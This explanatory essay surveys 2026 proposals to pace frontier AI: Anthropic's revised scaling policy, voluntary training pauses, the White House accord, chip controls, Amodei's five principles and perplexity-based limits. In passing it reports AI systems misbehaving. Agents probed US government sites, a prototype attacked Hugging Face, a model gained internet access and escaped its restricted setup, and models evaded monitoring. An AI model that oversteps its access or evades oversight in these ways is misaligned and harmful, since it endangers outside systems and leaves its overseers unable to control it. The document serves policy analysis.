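Anthropic once set itself a stricter rule than any of these laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, and a pause in development and release if the company could not build them in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though many left out firm promises to stop. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the commitment to pause.

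Part of the old policy had worked. Having to meet its own standard pushed Anthropic to build filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 and has kept. But Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached a threshold, and they mostly had not. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

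Anthropic's other reason was competition. An executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The promise had always been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found a footnote in the older versions that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also describe a perverse incentive for a company to interpret its own test results generously, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very costly pause.

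Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it, because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They are probably right about that. But Anthropic is no longer committed to stopping if it concludes in a risk report that the danger is too high, and it still largely assesses its own work.

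In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined that threshold as fitting two years of earlier progress into one, and reaching it committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its list. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so what the company has promised depends on the date of the version.

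### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI has halted training twice, both times after its own models misbehaved. It stopped some of its training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs were still on hold in August. On 25 September it announced that it had stopped training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

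The second pause ended within a week of its announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI barred internet access during training and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. This is good evidence that even a short pause can produce a specific improvement. It is less clear that the improvement was enough, because OpenAI alone decided when to restart. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

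Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wanted the time to protect the models' weights from theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

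Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If such a model appeared every three months, each would be on hold for about a sixth of that time. Staff could keep using the previous model, so research would slow by much less than a sixth.

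If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, a six-week delay in late 2026 would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay at the earlier pace. The actual loss is smaller because the company can keep improving its existing models and preparing the next run. Amodei calls the delay very substantial for companies that are seldom more than a few months apart, and it is longer than either halt OpenAI has described in full.

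Axios describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals might both prefer to slow down together, but either gains an advantage by carrying on while the other waits, so both carry on. The pauses of 2026 show that, despite this dilemma, companies will stop for days or weeks when they have a definite problem to fix. Anthropic did so even though it had no embarrassing incident to explain. No leading developer has yet stopped long enough to lose its place, as the 2023 policy might have required.

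### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should do the same, and a board committee should make sure that any problems they find are fixed.

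The accord creates no legal duty, and nothing in the four layers slows training or forbids a release. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding". Days earlier he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of putting the steps into law later.

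The accord also had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

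The accord's one real advantage over the earlier precedents is its use of outside auditors. The Biological Weapons Convention never had inspectors, whereas these auditors could catch a company that neglects its monitoring, provided they see enough and are allowed to report what they find. But each company hires its own auditor, and a bad audit carries no penalty. The accord may change little at companies that already give outside evaluators access, though it could do more at those that don't.

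### Models that anyone can download

Any of these limits would do less if people could get the same ability elsewhere, and open-weight models are the easiest way to get it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. Benchmark scores may understate the gap, since developers can train a model towards well-known tests. But the gap for a particular danger can be smaller than the average, as the strong virology scores of the open-weight model Beam suggest.

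A safeguard against misuse lasts only about as long as this gap. Even if OpenAI's safeguards stopped every criminal from using GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a hardened network every time in tests, criminals could download a model of similar ability by about spring 2027 if the gap is three months, or at the end of 2027 if it is a year. That delay is useful if owners spend it repairing their systems, but a few months help much less against pandemics, because those defences take years to build.

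The same gap weakens a limit on the most advanced training less. A downloaded model that matches last spring's best doesn't create the new danger that such a limit is meant to control, because developers have already had months to study models of that ability. The limit's success depends more on whether somebody else is training at the frontier.

American businesses have meanwhile come to rely on Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two congressional committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs see a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

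An American rule that makes domestic models more expensive or more likely to refuse would push more customers the same way. Most of them have no interest in pathogens or hacking, but if thousands of ordinary companies depend on a model, a government will find it much harder to ban, and an attacker who uses it won't stand out. Such a shift hardly affects a limit on frontier training, because a business that switches to a weaker model isn't training frontier models, although its payments may help a Chinese developer catch up.

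### Have chip controls slowed China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had little reason to flatter American policy, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers identified in data that Epoch AI published in 2025, and China had about 15%.

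The controls also had gaps from the start. DeepSeek trained V3, a model that came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The American government also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but let them resume that summer and in December decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

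The effect of the controls is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without them. The controls may have caused a lag of several months, but Chinese developers might have trailed anyway. The controls have not prevented China from producing the best open-weight models in the world, though they have probably made it harder for Chinese companies to train at the largest scale and to serve many customers at once.

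If the middle estimate of smuggling is right, the chips smuggled in one year would be enough for 68 training runs the size of V3's. Buyers scattered across a country would find it far harder to combine those chips into a single run at the frontier, where the largest data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one, and one or two good servers are enough for a model like V3. Chip controls can therefore support a limit on the most advanced training while doing almost nothing to keep a capable model from someone who wants to misuse it.

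If American developers are six months ahead and pause for six weeks, they keep most of their lead, but if they pause alone for two years, they will probably lose it. Their rivals might slow down somewhat too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of training their models on answers extracted in bulk from Claude. Without new American models to copy, rivals that rely on them would have to make more of the next advances themselves.

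## The limits proposed in 2025 and 2026 and the objections to them

OpenAI alone decided when its autumn training pause should end, and Anthropic will decide when to end its current delay. Most of the limits proposed in 2025 and 2026 would give part of that decision to someone outside the company.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

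1. A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a frontier model or puts one to work internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
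3. Embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors, get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capability grows across the industry.

The power to block training would be the biggest change, because no American law on frontier models now allows it. A check before release would have missed the prototype behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wants a clear administrative procedure for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

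Compulsory tests of hacking ability could cause more incidents like the July attack if the law doesn't also set standards for isolating the models. That attack and Anthropic's four incidents all began during such tests, and they happened because the companies had not isolated their models properly.

For the fourth principle, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. If a company finishes a stronger model every three months, a 90-day wait would make each model available for research at about the time its successor is ready. AI would still speed up AI research, but the models used would always be one generation behind the newest.

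Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That exception makes sense, but it is hard to police because a tool that finds faults in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable. A law would also have to define "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

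The fifth principle is the least developed. Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that would block a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Some in Washington instead want a federal law that overrides the states' rules.

### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

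OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

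To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

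*perplexity* = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten words. If it gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the square root of 2 × 8. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and ranks models in the same order.

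Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also improves on the computing-power thresholds in current laws. A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which such thresholds would not capture.

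But perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrict more now than it would have then.

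In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. The first is that loss misses capability gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on an index of overall capability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The second is that companies could cheat, because some changes to training make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

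The third drawback Kaplan raises is the most serious. If only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make misbehaviour more common. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but his figures are for OpenAI's models, so his criticism doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's account of itself.

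Even a perfect measure would leave the plan incomplete. OpenAI says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes calls the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh on a first proposal, but the agreement as it stands sets no specific limit that a company could break.

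### A prohibition with conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

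Under OpenAI's plan, a company may advance once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough for the next step, whereas the statement would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until most scientists and much of the public are satisfied. The statement's test is harder to manipulate, because no company can pass it by writing a convincing report, but it is vague and includes no method for measuring consensus. Developers also can't know for certain how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A law would therefore have to prohibit something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size, and would run into the same problems as the other thresholds.

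The institute's president set out more specific demands in September 2026 (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Companies would need one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it, and each time would have to guarantee that the system was safe and controllable. Executives would face criminal liability for significant harm. Countries would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets, and would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement.

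Exclusion from markets is useful because a large country or bloc could enforce it without a treaty, but it would not restrain a company that only uses its system internally. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid accidents they could be made to pay for. No company could pay for a pandemic, however, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent in the worst cases.

Aguirre welcomes calls for pacing but thinks the danger requires more. He and Amodei still agree on much. Amodei, too, writes that no one should trust large companies to regulate themselves, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. They mainly disagree about whether to slow self-improvement or stop it. A ban would be difficult to define in law because AI already writes code and runs experiments at every leading company. The law would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from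 AI that replaces them, and by Anthropic's own estimate Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. A waiting period avoids that problem because it applies to all AI research with a new model, but for the same reason it never stops self-improvement.

### Congress, the White House and other governments

Several bills in Congress contain parts of these plans. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or be fined at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems as they can over other products. After Amodei's first essay on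 pacing, some lawmakers called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 expires with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, and their leader in the Senate has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so an override would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction led to.

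Trump has not been entirely consistent about restricting AI. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and he told the United Nations (UN) that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements are compatible with voluntary measures like the White House accord, but not with giving a government the power to block a training run.

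The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement anyway. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

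The compact would deal more with how companies supervise their systems than with how fast they may improve them. Its reach is also uncertain. Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" with ties to America, Europe and China, but Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that his plan is likely to bring him into conflict with Trump. American and Chinese companies lead the field, so a pact that neither country joined would have little effect on the most advanced AI. It could still set common rules for access to other countries' markets.

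Amodei made a narrower request to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested starting with limited agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make such weapons by any method, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to keep them from terrorists. A ban that only repeated this for AI would change little, since anyone planning mass murder is already breaking the law. It would achieve more if it required governments to make AI developers test their models and stop them from giving dangerous help. Amodei's choice makes more sense as a first step that rivals could easily agree on.

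### Narrower measures

Governments could also do a lot to reduce the risks without slowing AI. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models would together remove most of the pandemic risk that AI adds. A screening law would need to cover every supplier, because a customer refused by one can try another. It would also need to cover machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, and other countries would need similar laws.

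Because dangerous questions are so rare, safeguards on biological answers block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. DNA screening mostly avoids this problem. Suppose one in a million conversations about biology comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 95% of those conversations but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block about 10,000 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare crime. A company can reduce it by giving verified researchers fuller access and applying the strictest filters to everyone else. Neither measure works for open-weight models.

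Faster software repair is the equivalent for networks. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026, and that its models found a large share of them. Volunteers who maintain other software lack the staff to do the same, so paying for repairs would probably help more than restricting the models that find the flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue generally for measures like these in *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast resilience (preparing society to prevent and absorb harm) with nonproliferation (limiting who can get powerful AI). They think nonproliferation will fail because training capable models keeps getting cheaper and the knowledge is widespread. It could also make the world more fragile, because if everyone relies on a few approved models, a single flaw affects everyone.

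They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud, and only its context shows which. Defences therefore belong where an attack would do its damage, such as in the email system or at the DNA supplier. This argument is convincing for fraud and for most network attacks, where defenders can learn from many small failures. It is less convincing for pandemics, because the defences take years to build and the first failure could kill millions. Limiting access for a few years could give governments time to build those defences.

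### Which danger does each proposal address?

| Proposal | Engineered pandemic | Attack on networks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, with power to block training or release | Yes, for the models covered | Yes, for the models covered | Yes |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Only by slowing progress | Only by slowing progress | Yes |
| Shared capability limits, measured partly by perplexity | Only by slowing progress | Only by slowing progress | Yes, if the measure is sound |
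| Prohibition on superintelligence | Hardly, since present models stay | Hardly, since present models stay | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Possibly, through safety checks | Possibly, through safety checks | Yes, as its main aim |
| UN ban on AI bioweapons | Yes, but it repeats existing law | No | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Safeguards on biological answers | Yes, except for open-weight models | No | No |
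| Faster software repair | No | Yes | Partly, since agents would find fewer ways into other systems |

Supporters of restriction often mention pandemics and attacks on the internet, but the most ambitious proposals mainly address loss of control. Even if all frontier training stopped tomorrow, someone who wanted help with a pathogen could keep using existing models, and would need only one that is good enough. Most of these limits would also fail to cover specialised biology models such as Evo.

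A general slowdown could still reduce the danger of engineered pandemics and attacks on the internet by giving defenders time, if they use it. But a government worried mainly about pandemics should start with DNA suppliers, and one worried mainly about networks should start with repairs. Neither measure would do much about a system that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Evaluators and limits on internal use are more promising for that danger.

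The measures can also conflict. A filter that stops a model from discussing software flaws may hinder the engineers who repair them, as when OpenAI's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A law that sets one threshold for all three dangers is likely to be too strict for one and too lax for another.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends on the costs of compliance being fixed. Suppose testing, audits and embedded evaluators cost a company $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million. The startup might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

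Amodei answers this objection by exempting startups below the frontier. Parekh notes that the five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for an audit. This answers the objection for the great majority of startups, which build products on other companies' models. It is a weaker answer for the few that hope to train a frontier model themselves, because they would face the full costs just as they became serious rivals.

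Sacks could make a better case against the fifth principle by arguing that a limit on the rate of improvement protects the leading developer. If the leader scores 100 on some measure, its rival scores 90 and the law lets each gain at most 10 points a year, the rival can't catch up unless the leader gains less than the limit. A cap on the level of capability has the opposite effect. If nobody may pass 110 until safeguards improve, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He offers this as a reason for companies to accept pacing, but a competitor might be suspicious of it for the same reason.

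Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. This is another reason for a public body, rather than the companies, to set the limits. Officials could still rely too heavily on the companies' advice, because most people who understand frontier models work for them. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to spot.

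### Would China overtake?

The White House worries that restrictions would make American companies lose ground to Asian rivals. Amodei shares this concern and wants to combine domestic rules with stronger controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block China's remote use of data centres. He also wants companies to protect their model weights better and the government to crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model.

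How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead and on how much it slows. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose the lead is nine months and both countries have been advancing at the same speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the old pace | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
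| 50% | Unchanged | 1 year 6 months |
| Complete halt | Unchanged | 9 months |
| 80% | 90%, because of chip controls | 7 years 6 months |

These figures are simple arithmetic and leave out how Chinese developers might respond to an American slowdown. But the table shows that the United States could probably maintain the modest slowdown that Amodei proposes alone for several years, whereas an indefinite prohibition would need Chinese agreement within months.

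The race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If Bengio and Amodei are right about loss of control, a country that wins by being careless may harm itself as well as everyone else. The Chinese government has good reason to avoid that too, so some agreement is possible even between rivals who distrust each other. Amodei's plan makes the negotiation harder, since it combines asking China to cooperate on safety with trying to keep chips from it. The two governments have nevertheless taken a first step. Amodei mentions in the second part of his essay that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

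A hotline falls far short of a verified limit on training, but it could let each government learn quickly that an attack came from an AI system out of control and not from the other's military. That would be valuable even if neither government ever slowed its AI development.

### Concentration of power

A government that can stop a training run has power over some of the richest companies in the world. A corrupt agency could use that power to delay a critic's model and approve a friend's, instead of using it to prevent disasters. Amodei's administrative procedure would help prevent this, especially if companies could appeal to a court. It would not help much if the government kept its evidence secret on grounds of national security, which is likely in cases about weapons.

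Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that limits on access would leave the technology in the hands of a few companies. Limits could also leave it in the hands of a few countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let only the countries now leading in AI train frontier models would create a similar division. Countries without a frontier developer might accept it in return for access to the models, but they would then depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing.

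Having no limits might concentrate power even more, because recursive self-improvement could widen the leading company's advantage. Competition, which OpenAI argues prevents a concentration of power, protects people only as long as no one wins outright. A cap that applies equally to everyone would keep competitors closer together. The objection that limits concentrate power is therefore a good argument against secret decisions and exclusive licences, but not against all limits.

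### Lost medical and scientific gains

Amodei favours slower AI development even though it could delay new medical treatments. His father died of a disease that doctors became able to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He accepts the delay because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

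The loss depends on the kind of limit as well as the length of the delay. A waiting period restricts only the use of a new model for research on its successors, so a hospital could use the model from its first day. A cap on capability withholds the next model from everyone. Filters on answers about biology slow AI progress the least, but they could hinder medical researchers more directly than the other limits.

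Aguirre thinks people can have the cures without the danger by building controllable tools for science. Existing models can do useful work. On the day Amodei addressed the Security Council, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new system of enzymes with features like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a finding that Amodei called preliminary. But one discovery is little evidence of how much more the next generation of models would find. If a cure needs a more capable model, delaying that model also delays the cure, unless there are already more promising drugs than clinical trials can test.

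A serious accident could also delay medical progress. If an AI system caused a disaster, governments might retreat from AI, as some did from nuclear power, and impose a much broader and longer ban than anything Amodei proposes. Hospitals could then lose tools that had nothing to do with the disaster. A year or two of slower progress would harm patients less than such a ban, if it prevented the accident.
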